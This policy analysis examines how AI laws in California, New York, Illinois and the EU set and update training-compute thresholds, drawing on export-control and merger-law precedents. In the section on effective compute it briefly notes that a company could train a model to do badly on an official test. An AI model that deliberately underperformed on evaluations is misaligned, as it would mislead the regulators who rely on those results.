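Suppose that a company trains a dense teacher with 400 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens. The teacher then writes 8 trillion tokens of text, and the company keeps the best 4 trillion. It trains a student with 50 billion parameters from scratch on those 4 trillion tokens and 16 trillion tokens of ordinary text. The computation is:

teacher's training = 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (2 × 10^13) = 4.8 × 10^25 FLOP

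writing all the text = 2 × (4 × 10^11) × (8 × 10^12) = 6.4 × 10^24 FLOP

student's training = 6 × (5 × 10^10) × (2 × 10^13) = 6 × 10^24 FLOP

| What counts for the student | Total (FLOP) | Above 10^25? |
|---|---|---|
| Its own training only | 6.0 × 10^24 | No |
| Its own training and the text the company kept | 9.2 × 10^24 | No |
| Its own training and all the text, as in the Commission's rule for private data | 1.24 × 10^25 | Yes |
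| The same model, after the company publishes the text | 6.0 × 10^24 | No |
| Everything, including the teacher's training, as Casper and colleagues propose | 6.0 × 10^25 | Yes |

The highest total is ten times the lowest, though the student is equally capable in every row. The Commission's 30% margin could also determine whether the student crosses the threshold. A provider that honestly estimated the private-data total at 9.6 × 10^24 instead of 1.24 × 10^25 would be within the margin and below the threshold. None of the totals reaches 10^26, so even the broadest rule wouldn't bring this student under the American laws.

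### How much detail to require

Casper and colleagues' main principle is to count all the computation a developer uses on the way to the final system, with a few exemptions. They would even count repeated calculations that save memory and branches of training that the developer later abandons. The Commission excludes the repeated calculations, failed data experiments, and research whose only benefit is what the staff learn from it.

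The Commission's approach gives a total closer to what made the model capable, but the broader count is easier to check. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that the European and American rules have relied on developers' own figures, without an independent technical check. Cloud companies' billing records already show how many chip-hours a customer used, though they don't cover a developer's own data centres. Chip-hours alone can't show whether a calculation was new or repeated, so outsiders have to trust the developer's figure for each exemption.

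Casper and his co-authors would therefore require an auditable, itemised report with a justification for each estimate and exemption. They also want to exempt work done purely to reduce risk, such as training a model to refuse criminal requests, so that the threshold doesn't discourage it. The Commission exempts safety testing but counts any computation that directly updates the model's parameters, which would include refusal training. The proposed exemption for risk-reducing work would need careful policing, since developers might describe ordinary improvements as safety work.

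Their remaining principles are to revise the rules regularly and to set separate thresholds for compute and cost, either of which would trigger the law. Paying people to write text instead of generating it with models saves a lot of computation but costs more, so a developer would find it harder to stay below both thresholds. New York's original $100 million cost requirement instead narrowed the law, because it had to be met in addition to the compute threshold.

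### Why inference compute doesn't fit

Inference compute adds ability without changing the model. A model can reason about a problem at length, check its own work, or make a hundred attempts and submit the best. Ho's 2026 review cites a roughly tenfold gain for early reasoning models on science and mathematics tests. With that gain, a model trained with 2 × 10^24 FLOP that reasons at length could match one trained with 2 × 10^25 FLOP that answers immediately, though only the second would be above the European threshold.

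Scher's 2025 comparison of two Alibaba models supports this finding. The newer model did better with about a tenth of the training compute. Neither result separates the benefit of longer answers from the benefit of training the model to reason, and the gains may be smaller on tasks where answers are hard to check. But the gains are large enough to move a model across a tier boundary. Hyperdimensional's newsletter essay *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*, written soon after the governor vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, concluded that OpenAI's first reasoning models would probably have fallen outside the bill.

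Adding inference compute to the training total wouldn't solve the problem, because the total would grow as a model was used, even if the model became no more capable. A model with 100 billion parameters performs about 2 × 10^11 operations per token, or about 10^16 for a 50,000-token answer. After a billion such answers, it would reach the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP on inference alone. An equally capable model with few customers would stay below the threshold.

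A limit on the compute used for each answer would avoid that result, but users could get around it by splitting a problem into many queries or running the model repeatedly. If the developer has published the parameters, people could do this undetected on their own machines. The developer also can't know how much compute answers will use before training, when it is expected under the AI Act to estimate whether it will cross the threshold. Under SB 53, the state department that reviews the law's definitions must similarly consider whether developers can know in advance that the law covers them, and whether outsiders can verify that it does.

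European law stops counting computation at deployment. The European Commission relies on a recital of the AI Act that includes only work to improve the model "prior to deployment", and the AI Office's draft specifically left out scaffolding, the software that lets a model use tools and work through long tasks. Computation used to answer customers doesn't count, but if a model writes the same number of answers for a private training set, the developer must count that computation toward the next model's total.

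A legislature could try to account for inference by lowering the training threshold. If reasoning during inference were worth a tenfold increase in training compute, a threshold of 10^25 would become 10^24. The lower threshold would be too strict for models that gain little from longer reasoning, and too lenient where a well-funded user could pay for far more computation than the legislature had assumed.

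## Keeping a fixed number that only the legislature can change

After deciding what to count, a legislature must decide who may change the threshold. California, New York and Illinois have kept that power for their legislatures. Companies and courts there know exactly what the threshold is, but it falls further behind algorithmic efficiency until lawmakers update it.

### The case for a fixed number

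A fixed number lets developers plan. Suppose a company is about to start a training run of 8 × 10^25 FLOP that will take several months. Under California's SB 53, it knows the finished model will be below the threshold. If an agency could lower the threshold to 5 × 10^25 halfway through the run, the company would face duties it hadn't budgeted for.

Courts can also apply a number more easily than a phrase such as "state of the art". According to AGORA's copy of SB 53, California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer. In such a case, the two sides might argue about which operations to count, but the court wouldn't have to judge how capable or dangerous the model was.

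Another argument for legislative control is democratic accountability. Deciding which companies have legal duties means weighing public safety against the cost to an industry, and voters can hold legislators responsible for a recorded vote. An agency with power over the number could bring hundreds of small developers under the law, or raise the threshold until nobody had to comply, with much less attention. *California's AI law works by staying narrow*, an article from the libertarian think tank Reason Foundation, praises the "clear and narrow scope" that the present thresholds give SB 53.

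These are good reasons to stop an agency from changing the number at will, but weaker reasons for leaving it alone, because a fixed number doesn't keep the law's coverage fixed. As algorithms become more efficient, developers need less compute to train dangerous models, so more of these models can fall below the threshold without any vote or public notice. Defenders of a fixed number fear much the same outcome from an agency. The Reason Foundation accepts that a fixed threshold will become outdated, and expects the law to need updating "time and time again".

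### Starting with a margin

A drafter can delay the problem by setting the threshold below the amount of compute that seems dangerous today. The margin lasts until better methods have cut the compute needed by the same factor, so a tenfold margin lasts 2.1 years if efficiency improves threefold a year and 1.3 years if it improves sixfold. The Reason Foundation assumes that efficiency doubles every 16 months, or about 1.7-fold a year, so the same margin would last 4.4 years. But that rate is close to the lowest published estimates, which cover only pre-training and leave out distillation.

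The drift formula also gives the margin that a legislature would need if it wanted to leave the number alone for a given time.

| Years the threshold should last | Margin needed at threefold a year | Margin needed at sixfold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 6 |
| 2 | 9 | 36 |
| 4 | 81 | 1,296 |

If the danger begins at 10^26 FLOP, a four-year margin would put the threshold at about 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP at the slower rate and 7.7 × 10^22 at the faster one. More than 200 models have passed 10^23 FLOP, so the lower threshold would cover hundreds of models from the first day, nearly all of them harmless by the law's own standard. Because a margin covers too many models at first in order to miss fewer later, it is better suited to light duties, such as registration, than to yearly audits.

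Any margin also has to cover the time it takes for an amendment to pass and take effect. AGORA dates SB 53's introduction to 7 January 2025 and its enactment to 29 September, and the law took effect on 1 January 2026, almost a year after it was introduced. Suppose a law starts with a tenfold margin and an amendment takes as long as SB 53 did. If algorithmic efficiency improves threefold a year, lawmakers would have to introduce the amendment within about 13 months of the law taking effect for it to apply before the margin runs out. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, they would have less than four months.

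### Review dates and expiry dates

A review date in the statute requires someone to examine the number at a set time. It takes little effort and gives legislators a regular occasion to act, but it can't make them vote.

An expiry date puts more pressure on legislators, because the law lapses unless they renew it, but they may still fail to act. The Export Administration Act of 1979, the basis for US controls on computer exports, expired in August 2001. The President kept the controls going by executive order under emergency powers. They still rested on that order almost five years later, according to *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006), a report by Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO). A state AI law might have no such fallback, in which case its duties would end.

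A drafter could instead let only the number expire and write its replacement into the law in advance. For example, a threshold of 10^26 FLOP might fall to 10^25 after two years unless the legislature voted for something else. If lawmakers couldn't agree, the law would cover more models rather than none, and companies that wanted a higher threshold would have to argue for it in public. Legislators would still have approved both numbers. This would offset drift better than a review date, but only once. The lower number could also be wrong by the time it took effect.

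### California's yearly review

SB 53 has no expiry date, but it requires the state's Department of Technology to review three of its definitions by 1 January 2027 and every year after that. The department must assess recent evidence and recommend to the legislature whether to update the definitions of "frontier model" (which contains the compute threshold), "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". Only the legislature can change them.

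The legislature was willing to delegate other matters. The same law allows the Office of Emergency Services to adopt regulations accepting compliance with a suitable federal incident-reporting rule in place of the state's own. In a California State Assembly committee analysis, the department's only stated role on the definitions is that it may offer guidance. Nothing obliges the legislature to respond to the review, so Lawfare is too generous in describing it as a feedback loop that lets the rules adapt promptly.

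In November 2026, the scope of the law was still unsettled. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, lists which companies to cover among the early choices that will shape how California manages AI risks for years. The state's own report that month mainly recommended oversight and emergency powers, not a new threshold.

Commentators disagree about which problem the yearly review is meant to solve. Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) treats it as a response to growing training runs, which could bring more developers under the law. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) had earlier treated it as a response to efficiency gains, which could let developers train riskier models with less than 10^26 FLOP. Its example was DeepSeek's latest models, which were below the threshold even though a US government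 testing centre had found them far easier to hijack than similar models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

The wording of the statute fits Orrick's reading better. The department must recommend a definition of "frontier model" that "applies to foundation models at the frontier of artificial intelligence development". The statute doesn't instruct it to keep covering models that pose a fixed level of danger, so it could recommend a threshold that left out a dangerous model once that model was no longer at the frontier.

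Even so, the department may have grounds to recommend a lower number. Anthropic says that some of its 2026 models advanced the frontier with less than 10^26 FLOP. If that is right, the current definition excludes some frontier models, and the review is meant to correct such gaps.

The law's criteria for the review include early certainty for developers, simplicity and outside verification, so a new compute threshold is more likely than a different kind of boundary.

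Verification will still be hard, because SB 53 doesn't require developers to disclose their training compute. A transparency report must give a model's release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions on use, plus contact details, and large developers must also summarize their risk assessments. Under the section on the yearly review, the department must take input from academics, industry, the open-source community and government, but it gets no power to demand figures. It may have to rely on outside estimates. Nesov's estimate for the Opus 4 models, for example, may have been four times too high. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, an error of that size equals about 15 months of drift.

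The department will also have little official evidence about dangerous models below the threshold. From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish a yearly summary of safety incidents, but developers only have to report incidents that involve frontier models. The whistleblower rules are broader, and protect certain employees of a frontier developer who report a catastrophic risk from any of its general-purpose models, including smaller ones. But the attorney general's yearly summary of those reports will be anonymous and aggregated, and the rules don't protect employees of companies that have never trained a frontier model.

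### The same number in several laws

If California changed its number, 10^26 would remain the threshold in New York, Illinois and the draft Great American AI Act. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes the states' emphasis on transparency as a good starting point, because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. But the compute threshold that determines who must be transparent is itself a detailed rule, and each legislature would have to amend its own.

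A shared threshold helps developers, who can calculate one total and know whether it exceeds the threshold in all three states. The states' agreement isn't extra evidence that the number is right, because they all took it from the same executive order.

The states will also review their definitions at different times. For each state, the table gives the drift from October 2023 to the start of the year in which its reviews are due to begin. California's law requires the first recommendations by that date.

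| State | Start of reviews | Drift at threefold a year | Drift at sixfold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | January 2027 | 33 | 290 |
| New York | 2028 | 98 | 1,800 |
| Illinois | 2029 | 290 | 11,000 |

The larger figures are very uncertain because rapid gains may not continue for that long. But even at the slower rate, the drift grows ninefold between the first review and the last. The reviews also produce only recommendations, so any new threshold would come later. If California acted on its first report as quickly as it passed SB 53, the new threshold would take effect in January 2028.

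A state that lowered its threshold alone would give developers a second boundary to track, and they would probably press it to wait for other states. But a correction could spread the way the original number did. New York replaced its own definition with California's about three months after the governor first signed the RAISE Act, so legislatures can move quickly when they have a text to copy.

A federal law could make it harder for states to correct their thresholds. SB 53 requires the Department of Technology to align its recommendations with any federal definition, where consistent with the law's purposes. If Congress adopted 10^26, the department would have a legal reason to recommend keeping California's number. The draft federal bill would bar state regulation for three years. If that also stopped states from correcting their thresholds, the thresholds would fall behind by a further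 factor of 27 if algorithmic efficiency improved threefold a year, or 216 if it improved sixfold.

### The thresholds for exporting computers

The United States has had a similar problem with export controls. From the early 1990s, exporters needed a licence to send powerful computers to certain countries, because the machines could help design nuclear weapons or break codes. The government measured performance in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS), a measure of speed, whereas training compute is a total. The level that required a licence rose from 195 MTOPS in 1992 to 1,500 in 1994, according to *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy*, a report for Congress (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006).

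In November 1997, Congress set an export threshold for computers in the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 1998. Exporters had to notify the Commerce Department before sending a computer of more than 2,000 MTOPS to any of about 50 countries, including China, Russia, India and Israel. Officials then had ten days to object, and if any one department objected in writing, the exporter needed a licence.

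Congress let the President change the number without a vote, but only after explaining the change to four congressional committees and waiting. The text of the act, in Counsel Stack's *50 U.S.C. § 4604*, requires each report to cover three subjects:

- how far other countries could supply computers between the old level and the new one
- every militarily significant use of computers at the new level
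- the effect of those uses on national security

The wait was six months at first, and Congress cut it to 60 days in October 2000. The arrangement was a compromise between a fixed number and a delegated power. Congress chose the starting point and could pass a law to block a change, but the President's new number took effect if Congress did nothing.

The wait applied only to the notification level. Presidents could change the separate licence threshold immediately. In August 2000, President Clinton raised the licence threshold for countries such as China and Russia to 28,000 MTOPS, while the notification level stayed at 12,500 until the following February. GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) and McLoughlin and Fergusson record the licence thresholds for civilian buyers in these countries.

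| Announced | Licence threshold (MTOPS) |
|---|---|
| January 1996 | 7,000 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 |

Between July 1999 and January 2002, the threshold rose about fifteenfold, or threefold a year. If every change had required legislation, Congress would have struggled to keep up. By 2004, most new desktop computers ran at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS. If the original threshold of 2,000 had still applied, a company would have had to notify the government before sending an ordinary office computer to India.

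### What the reports to Congress achieved

Congress required GAO to check the President's reasons, and GAO repeatedly found them inadequate. GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) examined the rise from 85,000 to 190,000 MTOPS. The President's report had predicted that servers with 32 of Intel's new Itanium processors, which reached about that speed, would be widely available by early 2002. It named ten companies that would make them. GAO contacted the companies and found that only Unisys was producing such a server by May. Commerce officials hadn't formally studied foreign supply because, they said, the industry "had made its case informally".

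The reports also fell short on military uses. GAO found little in the 2002 justification about what countries with experience of such computers, such as China and Russia, could do with them. Four years later, the President set a new threshold that freed 28 of 29 computers from licensing, all of which the Commerce Department had licensed with extensive conditions. The Defense Department told GAO that analysing every military use was impractical because there were too many and computing changed too fast. That may well have been true, but GAO pointed out that the agencies had never asked Congress to relax the requirement.

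The threshold rose despite these criticisms. This supports the argument against letting an executive agency move a number with few checks, since the agencies relied heavily on the industry they regulated. It also suggests that a required report achieves little unless a poor one has consequences. GAO's audits at least gave Congress a public account of what was missing. SB 53 doesn't have an outside body audit the Department of Technology's recommendations, although a bad recommendation can't take effect without a legislative vote.

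### Replacing a measure that had stopped working

The measure itself had also become unreliable. By 2000, people could link ordinary computers, which needed no licence, into clusters that reached about 70,000 MTOPS, two and a half times the licence threshold. GAO concluded that controls on individual machines couldn't keep high-performance computing from the countries they targeted. Clusters were harder to run than a single powerful machine, and a Defense Department analysis in 2001 found that they didn't offer comparable capabilities. Still, a training threshold has a similar weakness if it counts the compute used to train a distilled model but leaves out the larger model it was distilled from, because in both cases the law measures only part of what produces the capability.

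MTOPS also ignored how quickly a computer could fetch data from memory or pass it between processors. A 1995 Stanford study for the Commerce and Defense Departments called it a poor basis for export controls. In December 2000, GAO recommended that the Commerce Department convene experts to consider alternatives, and the department did so in 2004. It replaced MTOPS on 24 April 2006, according to the department's *Practitioner's Guide to Adjusted Peak Performance* (2006). The new measure counts high-precision operations per second and gives extra weight to computers designed to process long lists of numbers at once.

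It therefore took more than ten years to replace a measure that the government's own advisers had criticised. The 1997 act was probably part of the reason. In January 2001, President Clinton said he favoured ending the controls because no meaningful standard existed, but he kept them because the act required it. In May 2003, the House of Representatives voted 217 to 207 against repealing the relevant part. But the act doesn't explain the whole delay, since President Bush adopted the new measure in 2006 by reporting to Congress, a procedure the act already contained.

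### Who asks for the number to change

As ordinary computers became faster, a fixed export threshold for computers became too strict. It covered machines that anyone could buy, and companies lost sales when the government was slow to raise it. An AI threshold meant to track a fixed level of danger instead becomes too lax as AI methods become more efficient, so dangerous models escape scrutiny when a legislature is slow to lower it.

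The two cases also differ in who has a reason to ask for a change. The 2002 increase in the export threshold began with a letter from the Computer Coalition for Responsible Exports, an industry group whose members wanted to sell more computers. A developer with a capable model just below 10^26 FLOP has no comparable reason to ask for a lower threshold. Anthropic has asked for one anyway, and companies already covered by the law may want their rivals to have the same duties. But as training runs grow, more companies will cross the threshold with models well behind the frontier, and they will have good reason to ask legislators to raise it.

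## Writing an automatic adjustment into the statute

A legislature can write a formula into the law that changes the threshold on set dates, with no new vote or regulation. Some formulas let developers work out the threshold years ahead. Indexing the threshold this way also means that delay no longer favours the companies below it, because they would have to get an amendment passed to stop the change, whereas they can keep a fixed threshold in place just by blocking one.

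No enacted AI law indexes its compute threshold. The EU's AI Act requires the European Commission to amend the threshold when necessary, but contains no formula for doing so. The closest thing to an indexed threshold was in a US export rule that the government abandoned in May 2025, two days before companies had to comply.

### How merger thresholds keep up

American merger law has used an index for about twenty years. The Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976 makes companies notify federal officials before a large merger, so that the officials can decide whether to investigate. Like a compute threshold used as a first filter, the size of the deal only picks out cases for a closer look. The original figure of $15 million stayed the same for more than two decades while prices and the economy grew. Congress raised it to $50 million in 2000 and made it follow gross national product (GNP), the total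 output of a country's residents and companies, from 2005:

threshold = $50 million × GNP in the latest fiscal year ÷ GNP in fiscal year 2003

The Federal Trade Commission publishes the new figure each January. By 2025 it was $126.4 million.

This works because a government agency calculates GNP from a wide range of data and publishes it within months, and no company planning a merger can noticeably change it. GNP also changes slowly, and small errors in measuring it hardly matter. If the official growth rate were one percentage point too high for three years in a row, the threshold would be about 3% too high.

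No government publishes a comparable figure for algorithmic efficiency or for the largest training run. The companies the law regulates hold most of the underlying data, and both quantities can change severalfold in a year. The table compares four ways to build an index despite these problems.

| Design | Formula | Data needed | Who holds the data | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set yearly cut | T(t) = T0 ÷ g^t | None after enactment | Nobody has to supply any | Down |
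| Published rate | T(t) = T(t − 1) ÷ r(t) | A yearly estimate of efficiency gains | Researchers, who rely partly on developers' figures | Down |
| Share of the largest run | T(t) = s × M(t) | Compute of the largest run in the past year | The developer that carried it out | Usually up |
| Effective compute | The law covers a model if F × m is at least T0 | The model's score on a reference test, and older models' scores and compute | Developers, and anyone they allow to test their models | Down in ordinary FLOP |

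T0 is the starting threshold, and t is the number of years since enactment. The yearly fall in the compute needed is g if the legislature sets it in advance and r(t) if it comes from the latest research. M(t) is the compute used in the largest recent training run, and s is a share of it, such as a tenth. F is a model's own training compute, and m is how many times more compute an older reference method would have needed for the same score.

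### A set yearly cut

Suppose a law sets the threshold at 10^26 FLOP in January 2027 and divides it by three each January, so that it reaches 3.7 × 10^24 in 2030. A company planning a training run for 2029 can look up that year's threshold in the statute.

The law should apply the threshold for the year in which the developer trained the model. Better methods in 2030 make a new model trained with 10^25 FLOP more capable, but they barely improve a model trained with the same compute in 2027 and not updated since. Without this rule, the falling threshold would keep extending the law to old models that were no more dangerous than before.

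The legislature has to guess the rate, and any error compounds:

threshold ÷ compute needed = (true rate ÷ g)^t

The next table shows the situation after three years, when a threshold that started at 10^26 FLOP and was divided by three each year has fallen to 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP. The last column shows what would have happened if the legislature had kept the threshold at 10^26 FLOP.

| True fall in compute needed per year | Compute needed after three years (FLOP) | Threefold index | Fixed threshold |
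|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 3.0 × 10^25 | 8 times too low | 3.4 times too high |
| 3-fold | 3.7 × 10^24 | Correct | 27 times too high |
| 6-fold | 4.6 × 10^23 | 8 times too high | 216 times too high |
| 20-fold | 1.25 × 10^22 | 296 times too high | 8,000 times too high |

An eightfold error is large, but the index still does far better than the fixed number in the faster cases. An index ends up closer to the right number than a fixed threshold whenever the true rate of progress is above the square root of the index's rate, g. For a threefold index, that is about 1.7-fold, and most published estimates are higher. A tenfold index is riskier because it beats a fixed threshold only if the true rate is above 3.2-fold.

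If the true rate could be anywhere from 3- to 20-fold a year, the range that seems reasonable for most laws, assuming a rate of about 7.7-fold minimizes the worst-case error. The threshold could still be 2.6 times too high or too low after one year, and 17 times after three. The formula is therefore better suited to adjusting a threshold between reviews than to running unreviewed for a decade.

Where the duties are light, a legislature can reasonably choose a rate towards the high end, since covering too many models then costs little.

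Any falling index also needs a stopping point. A threshold that starts at 10^26 FLOP and is divided by three each year reaches 10^23 in a little over six years, which is low enough to cover hundreds of existing models. The statute could specify a minimum threshold, or an end date after which the legislature has to set a new schedule.

### A rate taken from published research

A statute could replace the guess with the latest published estimate, so that the threshold fell faster when methods improved faster. But efficiency gains, unlike GNP, have no official series. Published estimates disagree widely, and researchers revise them heavily. An early version of Scher's analysis gave 200-fold a year, partly because of errors in his data, and his later median was 16-fold. After one year, the first rate would have lowered a threshold of 10^26 FLOP to 5 × 10^23, and the second to 6.3 × 10^24. Using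 the early estimate would have brought developers of models between those two thresholds under the law.

The formula in the table would also preserve such a mistake, because each year's threshold starts from the last one. If one year's rate is twice the correct figure, every later threshold will be half what it should be. A drafter can avoid this by dividing the original threshold by the latest estimate of the total gain since enactment, instead of multiplying yearly rates together. When researchers correct an error in the estimate, the threshold is then corrected too. But it can also jump up or down without warning, and much of the appeal of an index is that developers can predict the threshold.

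Regulated companies would also have some influence over the index, because researchers rely partly on the companies' compute figures. If a developer overstated its compute, its methods would look less efficient and the threshold would fall more slowly.

A government laboratory could produce a figure that no company controls. Each year it could train small models with the latest public methods and measure how much compute they needed to match the previous year's results, much as Patel and Han did. But the laboratory would miss methods that companies keep secret, along with most gains that appear only in large runs or after pre-training. Patel and Han's result, 1.57-fold a year, is far below the rates at which companies seem to catch up with each other. An official index of this kind would be reliable, but it would probably adjust the threshold too slowly.

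### A share of the largest run

A legislature that wants to cover only the frontier can tie the threshold to the largest training run instead. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning describe how this could work. At the start of each three-month period, the regulator would identify the model trained with the most compute so far. Any model trained during that period with at least a tenth as much compute would face extra reporting duties.

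The tenfold margin allows for companies that catch up with less compute. It lasts about two years if methods improve threefold a year, and ten months if they improve 16-fold a year, which is Scher's median.

A threshold tied to the largest training run is attractive to a regulator because it keeps the workload steady. For each year from 2025 to 2028, Kumar and Manning's median forecast is 14 to 16 new models within a factor of ten of the largest run. The median is 6 to 8 a year for a factor of about three, and 20 to 24 for a factor of about thirty. By contrast, their medians for a fixed threshold of 10^26 FLOP imply about 17 new models in 2026 and 34 in 2028.

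| Models within a factor of ten of the largest run | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median forecast of new models | 14 | 15 | 16 | 15 |
| 90% interval | 7–25 | 6–29 | 7–31 | 7–35 |

The steadiness is largely built into the method, however, because Kumar and Manning divide each year's training compute among models in a stable pattern. If total compute doubles, every model in the forecast doubles in size, and the number within a factor of ten of the largest stays the same. The count depends on how concentrated the industry is. In their data, one model used 46% of the year's training compute in 2020. In 2024 the largest, GPT-4o, used about 10%, and their median for that year is 31 models instead of about 15. When they tested the method on earlier years, it gave a median of 9 models for 2021, but the actual count was 19, which was still within the interval. A regulator should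 therefore plan for the upper end of the range.

GPT-4o also shows that this index can fall. Kumar and Manning estimate that its training used 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, while Google's Gemini Ultra had used 5 × 10^25 the year before. A threshold set at a tenth of the past year's largest run would have dropped from 5 × 10^24 to 3.8 × 10^24, while one tied to the largest run ever would not have changed.

### Secret totals and efficient leaders

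Calculating a frontier-relative threshold requires knowing the compute of the largest training run, which California's SB 53 doesn't make developers disclose. Any error in an outside estimate causes a proportional error in the threshold. If the true total is four times the estimate, as can easily happen, the threshold is a quarter of what it should be.

A law could require developers to report their totals to the regulator in confidence. But every developer has to know the threshold to comply with it, and anyone who knows both the threshold and the share can work out the leader's total. If the share were one-tenth, a published threshold of 3 × 10^26 FLOP would reveal a run of 3 × 10^27 FLOP. The regulator could hide the exact total by rounding the threshold, for example to the nearest factor of three, but this would make the threshold less accurate.

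The leading developer can also raise the threshold for everyone, including for its own smaller models, by training one very large model. Few companies would do this just to avoid the statute's requirements, because such a run is expensive, but a run made for commercial reasons has the same effect. Basing the index on the third-largest run, or on the median of the leading companies' largest runs, would make it less dependent on one company.

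A threshold set as a share of the largest training run could still miss some frontier models. Anthropic disclosed in December 2026 that some of its frontier models took less than 10^26 FLOP. If the largest run of the past year used 3 × 10^27 FLOP, the low end of what the historical trend implies for the end of 2026, a one-tenth share would put the threshold at 3 × 10^26, more than three times the compute those models used. Even the widest margin in Kumar and Manning's forecast would put it at about 9.5 × 10^25, which would cover a model just below 10^26 but not one at 8 × 10^25.

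Indexing the threshold can also remove models from coverage even though they haven't changed. If the largest run used 3 × 10^26 FLOP, which is Nesov's guess for Claude Fable 5, the threshold is 3 × 10^25. A new run of 1.5 × 10^27, his forecast for Anthropic's next one, would raise it to 1.5 × 10^26. The next developer to train a model like Anthropic's efficient ones would then have no duties under the law. Kumar and Manning leave open whether a frontier-relative threshold is better than a fixed one, because the answer depends on whether a model's danger comes from its absolute scale or its position relative to the frontier.

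### The Diffusion Rule and open models

The United States briefly adopted a moving compute threshold in an export rule, the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security issued the rule to control exports of advanced chips and of the weights of the most advanced models. The bureau thought the risk of theft or diversion might be greatest at the "constantly advancing frontier of AI development".

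Exporters needed authorisation to send abroad the weights of closed models, meaning models whose weights the developer keeps private, if training had taken 10^26 operations or more. Models with freely available weights were exempt. So were closed models less powerful than the best open one, even above 10^26 operations, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher export controls new license exceptions aim to protect AI*, a trade law firm's summary. If "powerful" refers to training compute, the effect is roughly

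threshold = the larger of 10^26 and O

where O is the compute used to train the most advanced open model. If it refers to ability, officials would have to compare the models in some other way, and an efficient open model trained with less than 10^26 operations could exempt a larger closed one.

The rule had a second moving threshold for models developed from an open model. ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow* explains that the control applied only if the additional training exceeded 2.5 × 10^25 operations or 25% of the operations used to train the most advanced open model, whichever was higher. The two amounts are equal when that model took 10^26 operations to train. If it took 4 × 10^26, a company could use up to 10^26 operations to train an open model further without the control applying.

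This is a sensible index for export control, because a foreign government gains little from a closed model if it can download a better one. The index also partly avoids the secrecy problem. Developers of open models can't hide the number of parameters and sometimes publish the amount of training data, so outsiders can estimate O. But a single company, possibly a Chinese one, could raise the threshold for every American exporter by releasing a large open model.

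The same formula would do harm in a safety law. Once someone released an open model that could help an amateur make a weapon, developers of closed models with the same ability would no longer have to test them or report incidents, just as the danger became more widespread.

Nobody had to comply with the rule's moving thresholds. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) came out on 13 May, two days before the compliance date. Kirkland & Ellis' *BIS Rescission of the Biden Administration’s AI Diffusion Framework* (2025) reports that the department told its officials not to enforce the rule and planned to formalise the rescission in a later notice. The rule therefore provides legal text to copy, but no evidence of how such an index works in practice.

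### Adjusting each model for its methods

The first three designs set the same threshold for every developer in any one year, although some developers have much better methods than others. Effective compute corrects for this by adjusting each model's training compute for the efficiency of the methods used. An early proposal, written in response to President Biden's executive order, would have kept 10^26 FLOP as the reporting threshold for companies using standard methods. A company with better methods would also have had to report if it reached the same capabilities with less compute. For example, a model trained with 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP by methods four times as efficient as the standard would count as 10^26 FLOP.

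To calculate effective compute, an evaluator first needs a reference curve that relates compute to performance for some older method. The evaluator then tests the new model and reads off how much compute the older method would have needed for the same score. The curve that Gundlach's team fitted to transformers can illustrate this:

error = 1.9 + 86.2 × C^(−0.093)

The reference curve gives an error of 2.31 at 10^25 FLOP and 2.23 at 10^26 FLOP. If a new model reaches an error of 2.23 with only 2 × 10^25 FLOP, its effective compute is 10^26 FLOP.

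The estimate of effective compute is very sensitive to small inaccuracies. Near 10^26 FLOP, a change of 0.01 in the measured error changes effective compute by a factor of 1.4. If the lowest possible error were 1.95 instead of 1.9, and the other constants stayed the same, the same measured error would imply almost six times as much effective compute. This curve also comes from very small runs. A government that wanted a better one would have to train large models by outdated methods, at great expense, or persuade a company to share its old results.

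Heim and Koessler consider effective compute a better guide to risk than training compute, and expect a threshold based on it to need less frequent updates. They still advise against using it in regulation for now. Researchers haven't agreed on which test to measure it with, or whether to apply the test before or after fine-tuning. A model's error in predicting text is fairly easy to measure but is a poor guide to its practical abilities. A benchmark is closer to real use but easier to manipulate, since a company could deliberately train its model to do badly on the official test.

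The developer also can't measure effective compute until it has done some of the training. It can forecast the result, but Heim and Koessler consider such forecasts highly unreliable. Companies can tell in advance whether SB 53 covers them, but they would therefore struggle to do so under a law based on effective compute.

Heim and Koessler think the measure suits companies' internal use, because their staff have all the data. The best-known example is Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023. It committed the company to test its models for dangerous abilities after every fourfold increase in effective compute, including during training, and every three months to catch improvements made after pre-training. Anthropic could choose its own test and reference models, and a mistake would only have made it run an evaluation too early or too late. A regulator deciding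 who has legal duties would have to defend those choices in court.

### OpenAI's proposal to track perplexity

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested a simpler measure that also takes better methods into account. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* sets out the proposal, which The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) dates to 22 November. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token in a text it hasn't seen. Its logarithm is the same thing as pre-training loss:

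log-perplexity = average of −ln(probability the model gave to each correct token)

A model with a log-perplexity of 0.99 is, on average, about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2.7 equally likely tokens. At 0.76, the number of tokens is 2.1. A lower score is better, and a developer can lower it with more compute, better data or better algorithms. A company therefore couldn't escape a limit on perplexity by training more efficiently, as it can with a limit on FLOP.

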